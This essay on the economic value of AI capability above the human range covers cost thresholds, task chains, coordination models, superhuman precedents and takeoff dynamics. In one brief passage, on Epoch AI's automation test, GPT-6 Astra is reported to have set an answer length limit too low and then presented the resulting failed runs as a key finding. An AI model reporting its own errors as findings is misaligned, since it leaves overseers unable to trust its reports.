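A cost threshold compares the machine with a person who can do the same job. Above the level of the best human professionals, there may be no such person, and value can jump from nothing to a great deal once the machine can do the job. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes how a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Weeks earlier, betting markets had expected a proof in 2035, and one leading mathematician had expected none before 2050. An attempt with one irreparable gap would not have proved the theorem, though parts of it might have been useful. A drug that is too weak at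 any safe dose does nothing for patients, even if it is almost strong enough.

The capability behind such a success can still improve smoothly. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a system gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
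| 0.90 | 0.003% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.99 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 0.999 | 90% | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 attempts, nearly the whole change happens between 0.90 and 0.95. Cheap copies make the change sharper and move it to a lower level of capability, as long as the attempts don't all fail for the same reason and a proof checker can easily find the one that worked. A drug company can't test 1,000 candidates on patients, so it depends much more on the quality of each one.

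The forecasters' surprise is consistent with a steep threshold, but it is weak evidence for one because they may have underestimated how fast the models were improving.

### When nobody has to check

Work can become much cheaper once people stop checking it. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract for $1. A lawyer's check costs $20 and finds every mistake. Repairing a mistake costs another $100, while a mistake that reaches the client costs $2,000.

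| Contracts with a mistake | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $31 | $201 | Check |
| 2% | $23 | $41 | Check |
| 1% | $22 | $21 | Don't check |
| 0.1% | $21.10 | $3 | Don't check |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% removes nine mistakes per hundred contracts and saves $10 per contract. A further cut to 0.1% removes less than one mistake per hundred but saves another $18 per contract.

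If the firm always knew the mistake rate, this would be another kink, since the two options cost the same at the threshold. But the firm has to learn the rate, and it needs about 300 contracts in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If the system reaches 0.1% while the lawyer is still checking everything, the cost falls from about $21 to $3 on the day the firm stops checking. This jump in value comes from the delay in learning how good the system is.

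The delay is longer when mistakes cost more. If a missed mistake cost $2 million, the firm should stop checking only when fewer than about one contract in 100,000 contained a mistake, and it would need about 300,000 flawless contracts to establish that. Firms may therefore keep supervising superhuman systems long after supervision is no longer needed.

### Chains of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues study jobs in which one step leads to the next. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with the worker checking only the final result. For example, a data scientist might define a business question, have AI fetch and analyse the data and draft a report, then check the report and present it.

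If any step in the chain fails, the worker starts the whole chain again. With a management time of t per attempt and success probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain of AI steps is more likely to fail but needs no extra checking, so firms may give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a job has three steps, and a worker spends an hour managing each AI attempt, whether it covers one step or all three. The AI never fails at the first and third steps and succeeds at the second 80% of the time. The worker could do the second step in half an hour, while managing the AI on that step would take an average of 1.25 hours. But if the worker does the second step, the AI's first and third steps have to be managed separately. The job then takes 2.5 hours of the worker's time, compared with an average of 1.25 hours if the AI does all three steps in one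 chain.

The order of the steps matters too. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, every step takes five hours by hand or one hour per attempt with AI. Half of the steps are easy, and the AI always succeeds at them. The rest are hard, and it succeeds at them 10% of the time. A job with ten steps takes 50 hours by hand. With AI, it takes 30 hours if easy and hard steps alternate, and 26 if all the easy steps come first and form a chain.

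When work is a chain of steps, the return to better AI can fall and then rise. Demirer and colleagues show this with a two-step process. The first step is short, needs a highly skilled person and is hard for AI. The second is long, needs little skill and is easy for AI. AI quality, α, is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task of standard difficulty. It succeeds at the first step with probability α⁶ and at the second with probability α. Cost is working time multiplied by a wage that depends on skill.

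| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost | Saving from a further 0.01 of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | People do both steps | 18.0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | AI helps with the second step | 16.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | AI helps with the second step | 14.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | AI helps with the second step | 12.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | AI does both steps in one chain | 9.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | AI does both steps in one chain | 4.2 | 0.31 |

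Improving the AI saves nothing until α reaches 0.25. Each further improvement then saves less than the one before, so someone extrapolating from 0.75 would expect little further gain. At about 0.77 the chain becomes the cheaper option, and an improvement of the same size is worth more than thirty times as much as it was just below that point. With perfect AI the cost falls to 2. The slope of the cost curve jumps at both thresholds, but the cost changes continuously. Measuring capability on a different smooth scale would change how steep the curve looks but would not remove the kinks.

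Much of the gain comes from assuming that a low-skilled worker can judge the finished product, including the part that used to need a specialist. If the specialist had to check it, the chain would become worthwhile only at about 0.88, and the cost could never fall below 5. The assumption about the low-skilled worker is especially doubtful for superhuman work, which may be hard for anyone to judge.

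Demirer and colleagues compare the pattern to the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little benefit, or even a loss, until firms have reorganised around it. Their model explains the slow start but not a loss, because in the model better AI never raises costs. It would need to include a cost of reorganising to produce a loss.

They tested the theory on about 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do and a GPT model's ordering of the tasks in each occupation. Tasks that people gave to AI were next to each other more often than in random orderings. AI was about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did a neighbouring one, or 4 to 5 points when they compared only similar activities. This supports the idea that neighbouring steps matter, although neighbouring tasks may also resemble each other in ways the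 comparison misses. The data don't follow firms as AI improves, so they can't show whether costs fall sharply at a threshold.

### Competence and coordination

Capable systems may also be worth little to an organisation until it can combine their work. Executives have told Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive with AI, while their companies have seen no similar gain. These are anecdotes, and the teams may have picked unusually suitable projects.

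*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of capability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is skill at working with others, and it determines how well a firm's productivity holds up as the firm grows.

Their worked example is an economy of 14 people. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have a skill of 1 at both. Coordination is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill. A coder working alone therefore has a competence of only 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. If m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination, output per worker is

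L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the effect of having more colleagues to work with. It lowers output per worker when c is below 1, so there is a best size for the firm:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| People in the economy | Best arrangement | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
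| Six coders | One firm of six | 5.0 | 30 |
| Six coders and six writers | Two mixed firms of six | 13.8 | 165 |
| All 14 people | Two mixed firms of seven | 13.0 | 182 |

The coordinators are the worst workers on any individual test, but total output rises by 10% when they join. Each coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 alone, and each specialist earns 4.15.

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of copies of an AI, all equally good at coding and writing, for 1 per copy. Firms can sell to a very large market or to a small one. The AI falls into one of four regimes:

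- Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) at least matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination, without beating the best people at every task.
- Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
- Supercooperative AI has a coordination above 1, without beating the best people at every task.
- Artificial superintelligence beats everyone at both tasks and in coordination, which is above 1.

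| Regime | AI competence | AI coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With minimal AGI, all 14 people keep their jobs because a mixed human team is still far more competent than the copies. Their pay falls because the copies increase output, which lowers its price.

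Moving to supercompetent AI multiplies competence by 7.1, and output per copy rises proportionally, from 4.9 to 35.2, an elasticity of 1. The best size of an AI-only firm stays at about seven copies. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because each helps a group of very productive copies work better together.

Better coordination instead raises the best size of an AI-only firm, to 34 copies at a coordination of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. When coordination is above 1, output per copy keeps rising with size, and one giant firm can supply the large market. The supercooperative AI eliminates about half of the coordinators' work, and superintelligence eliminates all of it. (A pay of 0.25 is what a person gets by not working.) The specialists still have jobs in the small market because they cost so much less than a copy. Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to employment if superintelligence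 improves further.

The critical level changes the direction of the effect of size, but it doesn't make any particular firm suddenly more productive. The formula gives these outputs per copy for an AI with a competence of 1:

| Coordination | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 1.00 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1.05 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 11.5 |

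When coordination rises from 0.95 to 1.05, output grows by about a quarter at a firm with 10 copies and quadruples at a firm with a million. The sharp change therefore requires a market large enough for enormous firms and enough chips to run their copies. Once coordination is well above 1, firms in the model shrink again, because fewer copies can satisfy all the demand.

AI may be able to coordinate better than people because copies of one model can share their complete working notes and need not compete for promotion. *What fully automated firms will look like* adds that a chief executive sees only filtered reports, whereas a central AI might learn from everything its copies see. But current systems are far below the critical level. Estimates cited by Imas and colleagues imply that ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much, although this leaves out the value of finishing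 sooner.

### Gradual and sudden replacement

Imas and colleagues also follow employment as AI improves, this time assuming that people can earn 1 outside these firms. In the gradual case, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while competence rises from 3 to 3.4. People and AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces its specialists, going from the equivalent of 4.6 at the start to none once competence reaches 3.3.

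In the sudden case, AI competence stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. When coordination is just below 0.85, all twelve specialists work in human-only firms that compete with AI-only firms. At about 0.85, the AI-only firms become cheaper and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

This happens well below the critical level of 1 and involves AI firms of only about eleven copies. The same adoption condition applies, but to a whole firm instead of a task. At the crossing point, a specialist and a copy cost the same and produce the same 13.8 units, so employment drops abruptly but the value of production does not. The drop is complete only because the specialists are equally productive and have the same alternative to working. If some would accept lower pay than others, human firms would close one after another.

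Imas and colleagues stress that all these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They call the formula for output somewhat ad hoc. For instance, the best size of seven comes from the chosen value of 1.75, and doubling that value would raise the best size to about 15. They also expect that, in practice, regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would prevent a single giant firm. The model's more robust result is that tests of individual skill can miss a change in how well copies work together. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows with the number of copies when each has the same amount of computing power.

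### When jumps survive addition

An economy contains many tasks, and the jumps in value from individual tasks may not show up in total value. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, and each of 1,000 tasks adds $1 million a year as soon as capability passes that task's threshold. In one economy, the thresholds are spread evenly. In another, 800 lie between 60 and 62, and the other 200 are spread evenly.

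| Capability | Total value, thresholds spread evenly | Total value, thresholds clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | $100 million |
| 60 | $600 million | $120 million |
| 62 | $620 million | $924 million |
| 80 | $800 million | $960 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Between 60 and 62, the first total grows by 3%, and the second grows almost eightfold. Every task in both economies has a sudden threshold, so how steeply the total rises depends on how many tasks have thresholds just above the current capability level. Benjamin Jones suggests treating the automation share the same way, as the fraction of tasks for which machines have passed the adoption threshold.

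The same smoothing can happen across firms. Demirer and colleagues model firms that each have a rigid way of working but differ in how well they use the same AI. With the right spread of differences, the economy as a whole follows a smooth formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. They choose the spread to produce that formula, so the result shows only that differences between firms can hide the thresholds of individual firms.

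Total value also jumps if one task accounts for a large share of it. If a single drug were worth half the total, value would jump when AI became able to develop it, however many small tasks made up the other half.

When tasks are complements, their values don't simply add up. In Benjamin Jones's research formula with θ = −1, the limit on progress quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Total value can therefore rise very steeply as AI takes over the last tasks, even if the capability thresholds for automating tasks are evenly spaced.

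Several things could make many tasks cross their thresholds at about the same time. A cheaper chip lowers the cost threshold of every task that uses it. A regulator that allows hospitals to act on unchecked AI diagnoses could open many kinds of medical work on the same day. Many tasks may also lack the same general skill, such as keeping a long project on course. But those tasks can still have different thresholds, because a week-long project needs more of that skill than a day-long one. Differences in wages and in the harm mistakes do spread the thresholds out further, and firms take different amounts of time to reorganise.

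It is hard to tell from tests of multi-step work whether a model lacks a general skill. Imas and colleagues cite evaluations by the company Mercor in which earlier models scored 67% on self-contained tasks in fields such as banking, law and medicine, but only 24% on workflows with several steps. One missing skill could explain the drop, and a model that gained it might become useful in all these fields at once. Ordinary errors at each step could explain the drop equally well. If a model succeeds at each step 67% of the time, it completes 30% of three-step workflows and 20% of four-step ones. In that case, models would become reliable enough for short workflows much earlier than for long ones, so total value would rise more gradually.

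## Fields where machines have passed the best people

Models of bottlenecks and thresholds depend on numbers that nobody has measured for capability above the human range. But machines passed the best people at arithmetic about eighty years ago, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. In those fields, and a few others, we can see how much the extra capability has been worth.

### Arithmetic

In 1980 the calculating prodigy Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers in her head in 28 seconds. One core of an ordinary laptop does more than a billion such multiplications a second, so it is at least 28 billion times as fast. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated that computing had improved at least 1.7 trillionfold since people did it by hand.

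US income per person, after inflation, has risen about sixfold since 1940. Even if computing had caused all of that growth, which it didn't, a trillionfold improvement in computing power would imply an elasticity of value of only about 0.06, meaning that each doubling raised income by about 4.5%. The gain can still be large with an elasticity this low. If computing caused just a tenth of the growth, it is worth more than $2 trillion a year to the United States. Most of the gain went to the users of calculation, because competition drove its price almost to zero. The people who had worked as "computers" lost their occupation.

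Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones both attribute the low return to bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones adds that new research tools can create new tasks for people, which keeps the human share of the work high.

Early weather forecasting shows the same curve for a single job, with value starting at a threshold of speed and then levelling off. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that it would take 64,000 people just to calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened. In 1950 ENIAC, an early electronic computer, took about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast. A slower machine would have been useless for this, because its forecast would have come after the weather. A machine twice as fast would give 12 hours' notice, one four times as fast 18 hours, and one a million times as fast just under 24. In practice, value kept rising because forecasters used the extra speed for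 more detailed and longer forecasts, which were different jobs.

### Chess and Go

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Stockfish, a free program, is rated about 3600 on lists of computer players. The two scales match only roughly, because engines and people rarely play rated games against each other, but a gap of 700 points implies odds of more than 50 to 1 for the higher-rated player.

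Stockfish plays chess better than the best humans, but its developers earn almost nothing from it because they are volunteers who give it away. Players use it to prepare, spectators use it to see who is winning, and websites sell analysis based on engines. Prize money still goes to people because chess is a contest and the organisers keep machines out of it.

A better chess engine would probably add little value. Chess seems to be a draw with perfect play, and the leading engines are close to playing perfectly. They draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them start from positions that favour one side. Even someone using an engine to cheat needs only one that is somewhat stronger than their opponent.

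In Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A year later its successor beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. People learned from the machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose after AlphaGo appeared. The study used a Go program to judge the moves, so part of the rise may come from players imitating such programs. The improvement matters less for a professional's income than it seems, because every rival can study the same programs.

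### Protein structures

A protein's shape determines much of what it does, and measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. In a 2020 contest its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. No person can do this by hand, so AlphaFold's competitors were other programs and laboratory measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

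One of the few estimates of AlphaFold 2's effect on research comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which reported in 2025 that scientists who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This suggests that prediction increased laboratory work instead of replacing it. The figure may overstate the effect, because laboratories that adopt a new tool early may have been more productive anyway. The increase in structures also may not have produced an equal increase in useful biology.

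The link to medicine is longer. Benjamin Jones describes what a team designing a cancer drug has to do:

1. identify a mutation that causes the cancer;
2. work out the structure and function of the protein involved;
3. learn how chemical changes alter the protein's activity;
4. find a compound that disrupts the process with few side effects;
5. test the compound in cells, animals and people.

AlphaFold helps mainly with the second step. If the project takes ten years and a perfect prediction saves six months, the drug arrives 5% sooner. Predictions would be worth more if they led to better compounds. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and raising that share to 12% would yield a fifth more medicines from the same number of trials. There does not yet seem to be a reliable estimate of how many medicines AlphaFold has added. It became public only in 2021, so most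 drugs that began with it have not finished their trials.

Biologists also use much less specialised tools. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as tools like AlphaFold, for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. This doesn't show how much the tools help, but it suggests that a tool that helps with many ordinary tasks can compete with one that is superhuman at a single task.

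### Trading faster than anyone can react

Automated traders compete largely on speed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, so they could identify both the winners and losers of each race. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long.

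Trading firms race to trade at prices that are already out of date, and the winners gain at the expense of slower traders. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price step, but races were so frequent that the sums at stake in the world's stock markets came to around $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that market rules which eliminated the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

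High-frequency trading firms became much faster between 2005 and 2011 without earning more from each opportunity. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices briefly drifted apart, a fast trader could make a nearly riskless profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one stayed about the same. A firm still trading at its 2005 speed would have won almost none of the opportunities in 2011.

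Automation did bring investors some benefit. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. But investors would probably still get that benefit if trading were a few millionths of a second slower.

Trading may also reward better judgement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) include it among the eleven domains where they expect the most capable models to have the greatest impact, though they say many tasks in other domains can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Trading's inclusion makes sense if better forecasts help traders beat their rivals, as faster connections do.

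### Theorems and codes

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It is hard to say how much better the systems are than those mathematicians, because a proof shows only that a system was good enough to solve one problem.

The Riemann hypothesis describes a pattern in the prime numbers. Its proof is extremely important to mathematics, partly because hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis are now proven. The direct practical value is probably small, because computers had already checked more than ten trillion cases and anyone who needed the hypothesis for a calculation could act as if it were true. The $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered for a proof is not an estimate of the benefit. The methods in the proof may turn out to be more useful than the theorem.

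The result on matrix multiplication looks more practical, since computers multiply matrices (grids of numbers) constantly, especially in AI. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper in which OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A computer has checked part of the proof. The faster method had come out a month earlier, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had already given an explicit version.

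An exponent describes only what happens as matrices become very large. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps, it beats the schoolbook method only when

n^0.75 > C

With an overhead of C = 1 million, the matrices would need 100 million rows, and storing just one of them at ordinary precision would take 80 million gigabytes. This value of C is hypothetical, but earlier methods with very low exponents had such large overheads that standard software does not use them. No one seems to have estimated yet what the 9/4 method would save in practice.

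The November paper also implies that, if its whole proof holds, no future system, however capable, can find a method with a lower exponent. Any further improvement would have to come from reducing the overhead.

A much less important discovery saved computing time almost immediately. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation that Google performs when it trains its Gemini models. This didn't change the exponent for matrix multiplication, but it made the calculation 23% faster and cut training time by 1%. On a training run costing $100 million, that would save $1 million, as much as the Clay prize.

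Results in cryptography can leave most people worse off. Lattice cryptography protects data with geometric problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. In late November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. One presents a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

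For now, the papers are useful mainly because they help people decide which encryption systems to trust. That could be valuable if it keeps the government from having to replace its encryption twice. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal computers to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7 billion between 2025 and 2035. If a later version did break a standard, it could be very valuable to spies while making everyone else worse off. The papers are too new for anyone to have measured a gain or a loss.

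### When people edit the model's work

These cases concern what a machine can do, but its value in ordinary work also depends on what people do with its output. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this in an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked without AI, and the rest had one of 13 models. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the results out of 7. The table shows average grades on tasks that needed only analysis and writing.

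| Who did the work | With the weaker models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 5 to 6 |
| Person using the model | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |
| Person without a model | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's own grade by about half a point, but had no detectable effect on the grades of people who used it. People improved weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

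Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, but the pay makes that doubtful. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable task and another $15 for a grade of at least 5, so many of those with the strongest models could have doubled their pay by handing in the model's answer unchanged. More likely, they couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own. They may also have used the model for only part of the task, since they rated their use of it at an average of 3.6 out of 5.

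The strongest models outperformed the average participant, which is much easier than outperforming the best professionals. Participants needed only a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, most came from an online recruitment platform, and without AI they scored half the available marks. An expert who reliably recognised good work might have improved even the best drafts, or at least left them unchanged.

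Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, which would add up to a third over five years. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the reduction was about 5% a year and could have been due to chance, although participants had only a basic chatbot without access to such software. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% reduction in time, which implies an elasticity of output per hour with respect to compute of only about 0.03. The compute estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

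### Whole jobs

If human editing wastes the best models' quality, firms could remove the editor, but then the model would have to do the whole job acceptably. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do this on freelance projects such as architectural plans, animations and web apps, with human judges comparing each result to a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%. A client has little use for an animation that is only mostly finished, so each project has its own threshold that the work must reach to be useful.

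Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October version, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

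In November, Hong repeated the test with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the staff standard on any task.

That result is partly due to the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. It now partly automates that task. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing the rest. Hong and colleagues also point out that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria first.

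Superhuman skill is uneven. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra set a record on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index but trailed Fable 5.1 at software. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that Fable 5.2 often works at an expert's level but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A system that can prove a famous theorem may therefore be unable to replace a junior researcher.

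### Which shape fits each case

Most of these curves flatten, although several have a threshold first. None clearly accelerates. However, calculators, chess engines and AlphaFold are narrow machines, and could not be used for neighbouring tasks when there was little left to gain in their own. The curves for theorems and cryptography are guesses based on very few results.

| Case | Scale of capability | Shape of value |
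|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations per second | Diminishing overall; a single use such as a one-day forecast has a threshold and then saturates |
| Chess and Go | Elo rating | Saturating |
| Protein structures | Accuracy of the predicted shape | Saturating for work that needs only the shape; unknown for new medicines |
| Trading | Speed | Stepped for each firm, at its rivals' speed; saturating for investors |
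| Open problems in mathematics | Difficulty of the problems solved | Stepped in scientific importance; no measured practical value yet |
| Lattice cryptography | Strength of the best attack | Stepped, with a large loss for most people if an attack breaks a system in use |
| Office work that people edit | Training compute | Flat in quality; diminishing in output per hour |
| Whole jobs | Share of the client's or employer's criteria met | Stepped for each job; smoother across many jobs |

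## What each account implies for takeoff

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Better models could speed up research, and faster research could produce still better models, creating a feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the complete loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. No system has yet done this.

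Even if a loop exists, takeoff could be fast or slow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning whether a system that uses its extra intelligence to improve itself gains enough to make the next improvement easier than the last. The answer depends on how much added capability increases the value of the system's research, which the value curve describes, and on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

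### A condition for acceleration

A rough illustration needs only two numbers. The first, e, is the elasticity of value when the value is research effort, so a 1% rise in capability adds e% to the research effort a company gets each month. The second, r, measures the returns to that effort after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. When the total effort so far doubles, capability doubles r times. If the supply of chips stays fixed and A stands for capability, then

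research effort per month = A^e

A = (total research effort so far)^r

and together these give

growth rate of A ∝ A^(e − 1/r)

Growth therefore accelerates only if e is greater than 1/r, or in other words if

e × r > 1

Suppose r is 1.2. Each doubling of capability then takes 1.78 times as much effort as the one before. If e is 1, a system that is twice as capable also supplies twice as much effort a month, so the next doubling takes 89% as long (1.78/2). In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

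| e | e × r | Length of second doubling | Length of fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 months | 121 months |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 0.83 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 7.6 months | 1.9 months |

If the product of e and r is only slightly above 1, such as 1.2, the acceleration is slow, and a company might not notice it for a year or two. An explosion requires a product well above 1. In reality, e and r would also change as capability rose, and r must eventually fall because software cannot improve forever.

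The condition can be applied even though capability has no natural unit, as long as e and r use the same scale. If we stretch that scale so that every old doubling counts as two, e halves and r doubles, so their product stays the same.

### What the accounts say about e

We can learn very little about e from superstar pay. When stakes are high enough, a manager who is 0.2% better can earn twelve times as much, so the hundredfold pay gap between AI researchers is compatible with almost any gap in research output. High stakes do strengthen the feedback loop in another way, because a small lead brings in money that buys chips. But suppliers can't build chip factories and data centres fast enough for this to drive a takeoff lasting months.

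Long productivity tails raise e if they continue above the human range. Redwood Research has a guess for how far each tenfold increase in effective compute moves a system up the scale. Combined with AI Futures Project's exponential taste curve, that guess gives an e of 0.22 at every level from better taste alone. If taste instead follows a straight line through the same human data, e is 0.12 at the level of the best human and 0.05 at the level of the superintelligent AI researcher. More copies and faster thinking would add to these figures.

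In O-ring production, output grows most when a model improves at every task. If research has four stages whose productivities multiply, a model that gets 1% better at one stage adds 1% to output, while one that gets 1% better at all four adds about 4%. For a general improvement, e would therefore be 4. But if quality means the chance of avoiding a mistake, e falls towards zero as that chance approaches 100%.

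Weak links have the opposite effect. In Benjamin Jones's laboratory model, e is the share of research spending that goes to machines, which shrinks as the machines improve. In the table, r stays at 1.2.

| State of the laboratory | e | e × r | Next doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines as now | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.4 times as long |
| Machines 10 times as productive | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1.6 times as long |
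| Machines 100 times as productive | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.7 times as long |
| Machines perform every task | 1 | 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |

As long as people do a fixed set of tasks, better machines move the laboratory further from self-sustaining growth. In the last row, the effect reverses. The reversal can begin earlier if greater capability also lets machines do more kinds of tasks. For example, if machines were already extremely productive and each doubling of capability halved the share of tasks left to people, the limit on progress would quadruple each time and e would be about 2.

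Thresholds determine how suddenly e changes. If the last research tasks all become automatable within a narrow band of capability, a company could go from slowing growth to accelerating growth in a single generation of models. If a few hard tasks can't be automated for years, e would climb gradually. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* relies on a guess about whether the automation of coding will come nearly all at once or leave a long tail of difficult tasks. One of its forecasters suspects that the tail will consist of good judgement and alignment (whether the model does what its users want), since technical skill may be of little use without them.

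### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from when AI can do all of a company's AI research. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and hold the number of chips constant. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would follow within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

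These forecasts assume no pauses for safety checks or legal review. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

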